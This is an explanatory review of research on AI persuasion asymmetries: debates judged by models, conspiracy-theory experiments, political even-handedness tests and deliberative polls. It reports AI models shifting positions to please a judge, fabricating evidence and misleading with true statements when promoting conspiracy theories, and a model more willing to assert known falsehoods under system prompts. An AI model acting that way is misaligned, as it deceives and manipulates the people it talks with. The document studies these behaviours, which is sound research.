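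When Carro and colleagues let the models choose a side after reading a description of the judge, the models often gave up their own position for the one the judge seemed to favour. They rarely did this without the description. If models choose their own sides in an AI debate, their choices may therefore reflect the view the judge seems to hold.

### Better arguments for the losing side

The models' arguments against their own beliefs lost more often but seem to have been better. Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to pick the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

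Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more mental effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which might seem higher in quality. They are not sure whether this applies to AI systems.

Another possibility is that Claude 3.5 Haiku judged which position was right, while GPT-5-chat judged which argument was clearer or had better evidence. A lawyer with a bad case may write the better brief and still lose. Someone arguing against a bribe can simply say that bribery is corrupt, but someone arguing for it has to find specific reasons and examples. The debaters may therefore have put at least as much work into the side they rejected, and lost because it was harder to defend.

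A leaning may not always produce a half-hearted case. When GPT-4o argued against its apparent leaning, it offered evidence less often in the feminism conversations but offered more in the debates. The instructions may explain the difference, because they required the model to win the debates but allowed it to back down in the feminism conversations. The comparison is loose because the topics, reply lengths and measures of evidence also differed.

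Carro and colleagues also tested a sequential format, in which the second debater read the first one's argument before replying in each round. In five of the six pairings of models, the second debater won significantly more than half of the pair's 290 debates. An advantage is plausible because the second debater can answer everything the first has said and has the last word.

The size of the second debater's advantage is uncertain, because the first debater also chose which side to take. After reading that the judge disagreed with its beliefs, the first debater often argued the judge's side and left its own to the opponent. Some of the second debater's apparent advantage may therefore have come from arguing the easier side. Researchers could remove this problem by assigning sides and speaking order at random.

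None of these results show how much a person would change their mind, because both judges were models. A model judge and the debaters may share beliefs that many people would reject, and in this experiment the judge and one debater came from the same company. The attitude shifts in the feminism experiment are better evidence about people, though they cover only one topic.

### Do current models argue both sides when asked?

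The experiment by Chen and colleagues had almost no outright refusals, so refusal can't explain why the case for in-state tuition did so much better than the case against it. Models are more likely to refuse when researchers ask them to promote conspiracy theories.

Developers also test for differences in how models treat the two sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts, in which a model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. The requests might be for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the depth, helpfulness and evidence of the two responses. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The test used 1,350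 pairs on 150 topics, mainly from American politics.

In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was grading its own models against competitors, but GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92% of the pairs both models graded.

Refusal rates were low too, at 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Llama 4, the highest of the six models. These rates limit how much asymmetry refusals could cause. If all of Llama 4's refusals had fallen on one political side, it would have refused 18% of that side's requests. If each side's case would otherwise move people by 10 points, the resulting gap would be 1.8 points for Llama 4 and 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

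Hedging could matter more. Anthropic measured how often responses acknowledged the opposing view, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 35% of the time. Anthropic treats a higher rate as better, which makes sense for someone who wants to understand an issue. In a persuasion experiment, it matters whether the reservations are equally common on both sides, and an overall percentage can't show that. Opus 4.1's rate could be 46% on each side, or 80% on one and 12% on the other.

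A model that scores well for even-handedness may still persuade better for one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5 on Anthropic's test, but it had the larger gap between directions on the five-point scale on both issues that Chen and colleagues studied. Those gaps may come partly from the audiences, but the even-handedness scores would not have predicted them. The test also covers only one response to one short request, so it can't detect whether a model changes the subject or concedes after several exchanges, the behaviors in which GPT-4o's two sides differed most.

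Another reason for caution is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Anthropic tested Claude with its chatbot's system prompt, which contains instructions to treat politics even-handedly, and says such prompts can make a substantial difference. Developers and researchers who connect to the model directly can supply their own system prompts.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tests for a different kind of bias, in which a model expresses political opinions of its own, covers one side more fully or inflames a user's charged language. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 had about 30% less bias than earlier models. MediaPost gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and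 0.107 for GPT-4o, where a higher score means more bias. OpenAI describes bias overall as infrequent and mild.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That is a share of all responses, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with politics. The estimate also treats each reply separately, whereas a slight tilt could add up over a long conversation. Without an assigned stance, GPT-4o moved opinions about feminism by more than a third of a point in about ten minutes. This shows that a low bias score is compatible with a measurable effect on opinion, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o's replies were biased.

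These scores are for models from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, also includes a test of political even-handedness. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic treats this as a decline in honesty. It might also make the model argue more readily for whichever side it is assigned, which would reduce asymmetry caused by reluctance but not asymmetry caused by one side having fewer good arguments.

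### What the audience believes about the model

A model could argue both sides equally well and still persuade unequally if some people think it is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists disagree with, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the economists' view in three exchanges.

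Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One saw no message, and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third read that the model's training data favoured the political side opposed to their party. The last group read the same warning and facts about the donations and public statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. All the information was true, but the researchers chose different facts for Democrats and Republicans.

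Without a warning, people's agreement with their original belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). The warning without the material about Altman reduced persuasion by 23%. The general warning had no detectable effect, so suspicion of partisan bias seems to matter more than a reminder that AI is fallible. The strongest warning also cut the share of people who completely abandoned their original belief from 34.4% to 22.1%.

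The true reduction may be larger than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people by their first answers, so part of the fall in each group is probably regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.2 points in every group, the model's own effect would be 1.00 without a warning and 0.66 with the strongest warning, a reduction of 34%.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, and they showed little sign of having stopped paying attention. This makes it harder to separate the model's performance from the audience's reaction. The model had the same instructions in every group, but people who distrusted it raised more objections. If a model tends to concede or change the subject under pressure, those objections might also weaken the case it makes.

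This experiment shows how perceived bias could make persuasion unequal, but not that it does, because it tested only one direction on each question. Suppose each side's case would move opponents who trust the model by 10 points. If one side's opponents suspected the model of bias as much as the people who saw the strongest warning did, that side's case would move them about 7 points, while the other side's case would still move its opponents 10. The gap would look like a difference in the model's skill, even though the arguments were equally strong.

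Among people who saw no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. That should make it harder for a model to move Republicans towards Democratic positions. Chen and colleagues found the largest effects in that direction, on in-state tuition, so distrust of the model is unlikely to explain that gap and may have made it smaller.

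## Facts, falsehoods and the advantage of being right

When researchers had models argue for both true and false positions, the true side usually did no better on average, even though there is good evidence that facts are a large part of how models persuade. If models persuade mainly by presenting facts, the side with more facts should do better. For example, a model arguing that astronauts landed on the Moon can cite rock samples, photographs and the people who went. It has much less to draw on when it argues that NASA faked the landings, even if it argues both sides willingly and its audience trusts it equally on each.

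### Persuasion by weight of facts

The main evidence comes from the AISI experiments on 707 political stances, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom were counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants. In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave one of 19 models one of several sets of instructions. Some were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen before arguing. Another was to supply facts and evidence, and a basic version was only to be as persuasive as possible.

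The basic instructions moved people 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, and the information instructions moved them 10.60 points, or 27% more. Instructions to appeal to moral values and instructions to listen first both moved people less than the basic instructions did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The average conversation contained 5.6. When they compared the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

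The 0.30-point figure may not be the effect of adding one fact to a conversation, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. The information instructions also told the model to use analogies and address common misconceptions, either of which might have helped. Another result suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to choose among the persuading model's possible replies. With open-source models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 of a point each, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

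Chen and colleagues used the same information instructions in their American experiments and found no overall gain, because the instructions helped Claude and Grok but hurt GPT. They also had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each of 4,790 conversations relied on named sources and numbers. Conversations rated one point higher moved people only 0.007 points further on the five-point opinion scale (95% interval −0.013 to 0.026).

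That result is weaker than it looks, because a model may cite more evidence to people who resist, in which case evidence could help and still show no association with persuasion. Suggesting something to do after the chat, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, but a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone it has already persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues have better evidence because they randomised the instructions across hundreds of issues. Still, Chen and colleagues found that asking for more facts does not make every model more persuasive.

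### When one side runs out of facts

Even if every fact helps, the side with more facts does not automatically win. Suppose there are 30 relevant true facts in favour of a policy and 10 against it, and each one the model mentions moves people 0.30 of a point. These numbers are invented apart from the 0.30:

| Claims that fit in the conversation | Case for | Case against, true facts only | Case against, with invented facts |
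|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

Neither side runs out of facts in a short conversation, and in a long one the case against falls behind only if the model is unwilling to make things up. This is Heckett's point about the economist with more examples in reserve, applied to a conversation with no opponent. The table treats all facts as equally persuasive, but a model with 30 to choose from could pick the more persuasive ones, which might give it some advantage even in a short conversation.

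In the British study, the models that made many more claims than most were less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when given the information instructions, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. Rand's explanation was that a model that needs a great many facts runs out of good ones and uses worse ones. At 5.6 claims per conversation, most of the models in the study were probably nowhere near that point.

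The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions averaged 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations. They therefore made about 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 1 in an average conversation, but they also made about three times as many accurate claims (about 16, compared with 5).

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether falsehoods make a model more persuasive, by telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instructions (a change of −0.73 points, *p* = 0.157). They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion and not a cause. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of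 the effect of lying. A model may also find enough true material for either side of ordinary political issues that it gains little by inventing more. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those arguing for left-leaning ones but, in Canada and Poland, about as persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not report whether models argued better for the left or the right in the British study, although its stances were politically balanced. None of the 170 tables listed in their supplement breaks down persuasion by the political lean of the stance. Other researchers could attempt this with the published data, but they would have to compare different statements.

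### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran a much more direct test. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it, with the side chosen at random. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true. If being right makes an argument more persuasive, the arguments against these theories should have done better.

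The first three experiments all used GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards removed in Study 1 and in its standard version in Studies 2 and 3. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in Studies 1 and 2, but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in Study 3. The shifts are in points out of 100, and a "false" claim is one that the fact-checker rated below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

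| | Rise in belief after the case for | Fall in belief after the case against | False claims in the case for | False claims in the case against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Study 2: standard model | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3: accurate claims only | 4.55 | 10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In Studies 1 and 2, the model persuaded people about equally well that the conspiracy theory was true and that it was false. One study found a small advantage for the conspiracy theory and the other a small advantage for the truth. The precision-weighted average is about 0.35 of a point in favour of the conspiracy theory, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 2.2. This is some of the best evidence in the literature that models persuade equally well in either direction. It rules out an average advantage for the truth of more than about 1.5 points,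 if people's beliefs would have stayed the same without the argument.

None of the four experiments had a control group to confirm this, but Costello and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people who talked with an AI about an unrelated topic barely changed their beliefs.

Participants showed little sign of noticing that the case for the theory contained more falsehoods. In Study 1, they rated its arguments as stronger than those against (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more new information from it (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10). Costello and colleagues suggest that people cannot check claims during a conversation, so false claims persuade them as well as true ones. People may also have preferred the model that took their suspicions seriously, whatever the quality of its evidence.

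Jones and colleagues found a similar result on questions with definite answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about physics, probability and logic and then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer. Students accepted the model's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true. The experiment was small, and a modest advantage for truth is still possible, since the 95% interval for the change in confidence runs from about 20 points in favour of falsehood to about 5 in favour of truth.

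The students knew little about those last questions, and their average confidence was only 21%. They had been much more confident about the questions they discussed first, where they accepted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 61%. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits the pattern across all four of the team's experiments, in which the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident. A plausible reason is that people can catch a falsehood only if they know something that conflicts with it, and those who are confidently right are more likely to know such a thing than those who are guessing. The participants in the conspiracy experiments were all unsure, so a truth advantage may have been unusually hard to find there.

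### Telling the model to be accurate

Study 3 suggests that a simple instruction can give the truth an advantage. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for the conspiracy theory lost almost two-thirds of their effect, while its arguments against it worked about as well as before. The 6.4-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

There were two reasons for this. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not do so. It often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be 4.55, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the remaining conversations:

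0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

So even when the model did argue for the theory, it persuaded people less than in Study 2, where the effect was 11.9 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the conversations in which the model failed to argue its side, but by this calculation those conversations account for a little over 3 points and weaker arguments for about 4.

It is less certain that weaker arguments alone would leave the truth with an advantage. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have argued either side, the case against the theory was ahead by 3.09 points, with an interval from 0.06 to 6.12. Study 3 also used a separate sample, about ten years younger on average than the first two, so its comparison with Study 2 isn't randomised. The case against the theory had a steady effect, so the younger sample is unlikely to explain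 the result.

The instruction barely changed how many checkable claims the model made. Conversations averaged 12.6 in Study 2 and 12.0 in Study 3, counting both sides together. GPT-4o apparently didn't run out of true claims in favour of conspiracy theories, but the true claims it found were less convincing than the claims it had made up. The averages don't reflect this difference because weak and decisive evidence count equally.

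### Misleading with true statements

A model can be fairly persuasive on the wrong side without saying anything false. To argue that NASA faked the Moon landings, it could point out that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union and that NASA no longer has the original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast. Both statements are true, but neither is much of a reason to think the landings were fake. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering.

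Costello and colleagues examined the quarter of conversations in each study with the most accurate claims. When the model argued for the conspiracy theory in these conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. Some of these conversations may have been about theories that are easier to defend honestly. The topics included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, for which a model can find more real evidence than for a flat Earth. But the rises in Studies 1 and 2 are close to the averages for all conversations, which suggests that false claims did not cause most of the increase in belief.

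This limits the usefulness of fact-checking. A checker that examines one claim at a time would approve each statement about the Moon landings, because the problem is what the model left out and the conclusion its statements suggested. An instruction to be accurate has the same weakness if the model applies it only to individual claims.

### Newer models

In Study 4, 1,272 people talked with one of four newer models, which all had their normal safeguards and the same permission to invent evidence. Three of them promoted conspiracy theories readily:

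| Model | Rise in belief after the case for | Fall in belief after the case against | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims in the case for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |

On average, the three models were almost exactly as persuasive when promoting the theory as when arguing against it, but this may not be true of each model. Claude did better when promoting it and Gemini did better when arguing against it, each by slightly more than two standard errors. Part of Gemini's gap probably comes from the 12% of conversations in which it did not promote the theory as instructed. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and raised belief the most. There is no sign here that lying more makes a model more persuasive, but comparing three models that differ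 in many other ways can't establish that lying doesn't help.

By contrast, when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. People who talked with it ended up believing the theory 14.0 points less. This result mostly reflects how rarely GPT-5.2 complied with the instruction. It doesn't show that the truth has an enormous persuasive advantage, or that GPT-5.2 would have been less persuasive if it had tried to promote the theory.

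### Where the truth did better

Being right may still have given some advantage. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case for the theory produced more small shifts, so the averages were almost equal. In Study 4, the case against also produced more large shifts. The case against a theory may sometimes include an argument that settles the matter, such as a simple physical explanation for the trails behind aircraft, and a false theory is less likely to have such an argument in its favor.

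The limits of the scale explain part of this difference. Everyone began between 25 and 75, with an average of 55, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points. If starting beliefs followed a bell curve with the published spread, about two-thirds of participants would have had room to rise that far and about nine-tenths to fall that far. Among people with enough room, the share who moved at least 40 points would be roughly 10% for rises and 18% for falls.

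Corrections also worked well. After an AI had argued for a theory, people read that it might have given them false information, then talked with a second model that rebutted the false claims. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2 belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One Study 2 participant's belief in a theory about chemicals in aircraft trails began at 49, rose to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and fell to 10 after the correction.

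Conditions for the correction were close to ideal, since it came immediately and the second model had the full transcript and the instructions behind the deception. Even so, people who received it ended up believing the theory more than people who had only heard the case against it, whose belief fell by 12 to 13 points. This may be partly because the correction rebutted particular false claims and did not argue against the whole theory. The researchers also did not test the reverse order, in which one model talks people out of a theory and another then tries to talk them back into it. The corrections could therefore have worked as much because they came last as because they were true.

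The truth had its clearest advantage in what people said they would share. In Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory raised the share who would probably publish a supporting post by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by about 4 with Gemini. Among conversations in which the model argued as instructed, the case against the theory changed intended sharing roughly three times as much as the case for it.

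People became less willing to spread the theory even when the model had not reduced their belief in it. This suggests that they were protecting their reputations, and a little doubt may be enough to stop someone from posting an accusation. If so, the advantage might belong to whichever side is safer to repeat in public, rather than to the true one. The finding also covers only what people said they would do, since nobody published anything.

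### From conspiracy theories to policies and values

Evidence is more evenly balanced between the two sides on most policy questions than on conspiracy theories. For example, a model can cite real economic research for or against a higher minimum wage. Telling models to use only accurate claims might therefore not weaken either side much. The instruction would still help when one side's usual arguments depend on false claims. It would do less to prevent selective use of evidence, because a model could cite only the studies that support its side and describe them all accurately.

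The conspiracy experiments also give some evidence on whether conservatives are easier to persuade, one of the explanations that Chen and colleagues considered for their results. In a pooled analysis, Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between people's politics and how far a model could move them, though people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. The lack of a link with politics counts somewhat against the idea that one side is generally easier to persuade, but beliefs about conspiracies may work differently from party positions. The analysis also combined the two directions, so it could have missed a group that was easy to move one way and hard to move the other.

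Even if facts give a real advantage, that advantage might favour the wrong side of a value question, because a model that persuades by listing facts will do better for the side whose reasons are easy to measure. In the earlier example of a proposal to ban cars from a town centre, shops can report exactly how much trade they have lost, but it is hard to put a number on how much more pleasant the streets have become. The case against the ban would then contain more checkable claims, even if most residents, on reflection, cared more about the streets.

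Facts can settle even less in moral dilemmas, yet in several experiments on them, advice changed people's answers whether or not it came with reasons. Information density cannot explain this kind of persuasion, and it explains little about the part of a policy dispute that remains once both sides accept the same facts.

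## Whether people move toward the better-supported side of a value question

Once both sides accept the same facts, the better-supported side's only remaining advantage is the merit of its position. Researchers can't test for that advantage without a way to measure how well each side is supported.

### What "better supported" could mean

One test of which side is better supported is whether each side's factual premises are true. In a debate over banning cars from a town centre, for example, shopkeepers might warn that a ban would halve their trade. If shops in similar towns lost only 5%, their case is weaker than it sounded. This test is the easiest to apply, but a side that relies on bad figures could still be right about what matters more.

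Another test is whether an argument survives objections. Someone who says that a ban violates drivers' freedom should be able to explain why speed limits don't. But somebody has to judge whether the explanation succeeds, and if the judge is an audience, the test measures persuasion again. An argument may also survive only because nobody capable has attacked it. And a fanatic who accepts every ugly implication of a principle can be hard to catch in a contradiction.

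Researchers have mostly used a different standard, the view people reach after informed discussion. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the survey again. James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues call the resulting views "considered judgments" in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*.

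Its weakness is that the result depends on the event as well as the arguments. Organisers choose the briefing material and the experts, and another sample of citizens might have moved differently. The average can also hide how individuals moved. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberation that moves everyone in parallel from deliberation that changes who agrees with whom. An average shift of one point might mean that everyone found the same argument slightly convincing, or that many people moved in each direction and a few more went one way.

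### Conversations compared with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of language models with the results of four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The polls covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half the topics were about American policy, such as taxes, energy and voting, and half were about how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to a topic and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants were assigned to discuss the topic with the model, and a control group talked with it about travel.

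Nobody assigned the models a stance. In the policy conversations, their only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, and participants began with an editable message that asked the model to be a discussion partner. The experiment therefore measures how models influence people by default, not how well they can argue an assigned side.

On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on American policy and 1.30 points on chatbots. These averages count changes in either direction, so they include some of the variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice. Across proposals, the average shift after talking with a model tended to go in the same direction as the shift in the deliberative poll, a statistically significant association for American policy (*p* = 0.02) and chatbots (*p* = 0.01).

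The *p*-values allow only a rough estimate of how closely the two sets of shifts match. Each half of the benchmark has about 30 proposals. If each proposal counts as an independent observation, both *p*-values correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.4, so the shifts in the polls would account for about a fifth of the variation in the shifts after conversations. The true match may be closer, because random error in both sets of averages tends to lower the correlation. But some proposals are nearly the same question, such as three about using ranked-choice voting in local, state and congressional elections, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated proposals would.

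Hewitt and colleagues found no such association in the control group and conclude that discussing the topic caused the match. They are probably right, but the control group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a weak association would have been harder to detect.

The six models influenced people in similar ways. Their effects differed significantly on only one topic, emissions targets (*p* = 0.01). With 12 topics, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that extreme even if the models had identical effects. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Participants noticed differences in style, rating DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and GPT-5 lower on most of these measures, although GPT-5 had about the same influence on their views.

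In the polls on American policy, deliberation narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 of a point, but the gap barely changed after the conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, though they did not test this.

In AI debate, the match with deliberative polls may come from the models' leanings. Models may lean towards the same views that citizens reach in those polls, perhaps because both have absorbed the same expert opinion. People would then move towards those views even if the model could have argued the other side just as persuasively. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, add that models could be moving people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. A direct test would have models argue both for and against each of the 65 proposals,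 to people chosen at random. If merit makes a side more persuasive, and deliberation is a fair guide to merit, arguments for the side that gained support in the polls should move people further.

### Arguments that more people accept

Moral argument theory uses the kinds of argument that support each side of a moral issue to predict which side will gain support. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues tested it on 74 issues in a 2019 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Arguments for same-sex marriage, for example, appeal to fairness, while arguments against it appeal to authority and purity, which fewer people find relevant. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says opinion changes more slowly on euthanasia because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

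The theory assumes that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. It also assumes that arguments about loyalty, authority and purity move only "moral conservatives", who respond equally to all six kinds. An opinion has an *argument advantage* if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite opinion.

In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues showed 965 people in the United States and Greece a list of arguments. For each issue, participants rated how well each argument could support their own position, and then how well it could support the opposite one. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

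argument advantage = average harm, fairness and liberty rating for the opinion − the same average for the opposite opinion

Accepting homosexuality scored 0.57, accepting lying 0.01, and following traditional gender roles −0.45. The Greek and American scores were almost identical. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) had found similar agreement among people in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel.

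A small advantage can move a whole population. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* the share in the whole population. In each period, a person has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If they disagree with it, they switch with probability *s*, except that liberals give up the advantaged opinion with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. The changes in one period are then:

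- among liberals: *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]
- among conservatives: *ds*(*p* − *c*)

If both groups start evenly divided, so that *l*, *c* and *p* are all 0.5, the first change is *dsa*/4 among liberals and zero among conservatives. But once some liberals have switched, *p* is larger than *c*. Conservatives then hear the advantaged opinion more often than its opposite, so they start moving towards it too.

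Strimling and colleagues compared argument advantages with changes in answers to 33 survey questions in 94 societies from the 1980s onwards. The two had a correlation of 0.63 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83). The odds of someone accepting homosexuality nearly doubled every ten years, enough to raise support from 50% to about 66%. Opinion also moved faster toward the side with the argument advantage in societies that relied more on harm and fairness.

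The theory clearly failed for the opinion that legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens, which had an advantage of 0.47 but lost support. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration changed people's concerns, which the theory doesn't account for. The 33 questions also include three about abortion and two about homosexuality, so they are not 33 independent tests. A correlation with long-term trends can't show that arguments caused them, since growing prosperity might have made people care more about individual rights.

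*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which 375 people received moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could persuade people across the political spectrum, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity persuaded conservatives. Earlier experiments on which arguments persuade which people had mixed results.

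The same group's work on language models has so far been about prediction rather than persuasion. Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, examined how accurately GPT-4 estimates moral opinion in different countries.

### An asymmetry that comes from the audience

If the theory is right, a model that argues both sides equally well will still be more persuasive for one side. Suppose an argument for the advantaged opinion converts 10% of the people who reject it, whether they are liberal or conservative, while an argument against it converts 10% of the conservatives who hold it but only 6% of the liberals. If half of each audience is liberal, the argument for the opinion converts 10% and the argument against it converts 8%. If three-quarters of each audience is liberal, the figures are 10% and 7%. The gap would be the same if a human made the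 same arguments.

This could help explain two asymmetries in earlier experiments. Accepting equal rights for legal immigrants and rejecting traditional gender roles both have large argument advantages. If those advantages carry over to related issues, the case for in-state tuition should be more persuasive than the case against it, as Chen and colleagues found, and "feminism has not gone far enough" should be more persuasive than "feminism has gone too far", as Frantzi and colleagues found.

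These scores may not apply to the issues in the persuasion experiments. The tuition policy was about illegal immigrants, and its opponents can appeal to fairness too. In the feminism experiment, GPT-4o also handled objections much worse on one side. The minimum wage looks like a counterexample, because harm and fairness seem to favour raising it, yet the case against raising it moved people further on the five-point scale. Researchers could easily settle this by measuring argument advantages for the issues they use in persuasion experiments. Even then, a ten-minute conversation might be too short to reveal the effect, because the theory requires only a slight tendency to move toward the better-supported side, which accumulates over decades.

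### Do better arguments persuade more?

A merit advantage also requires people to respond to the quality of an argument. The cleanest test keeps the recommendation the same and changes the reasons for it.

Landes and colleagues varied the reasons a model gave for its advice in their third study, with 663 people in Britain. The model always recommended the selfish option, such as selling a laptop to a stranger instead of keeping a promise to an uncle. One group read sensible reasons for the recommendation, a second read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

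People moved 6.9 points away from the recommendation when it came with absurd reasons, and 6.9 points towards it when it came with none. Sensible reasons did not do significantly better than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a model's moral advice if it seems good enough, without being persuaded by its reasons.

Good reasons may have mattered more than this suggests. The published averages imply that sensible reasons moved people about 9.9 points, roughly 3 more than no reasons, with a standard error of about 2 for the difference. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so good reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect. The version without reasons also repeated the main reason for selling to the stranger, that the stranger would pay $100 more.

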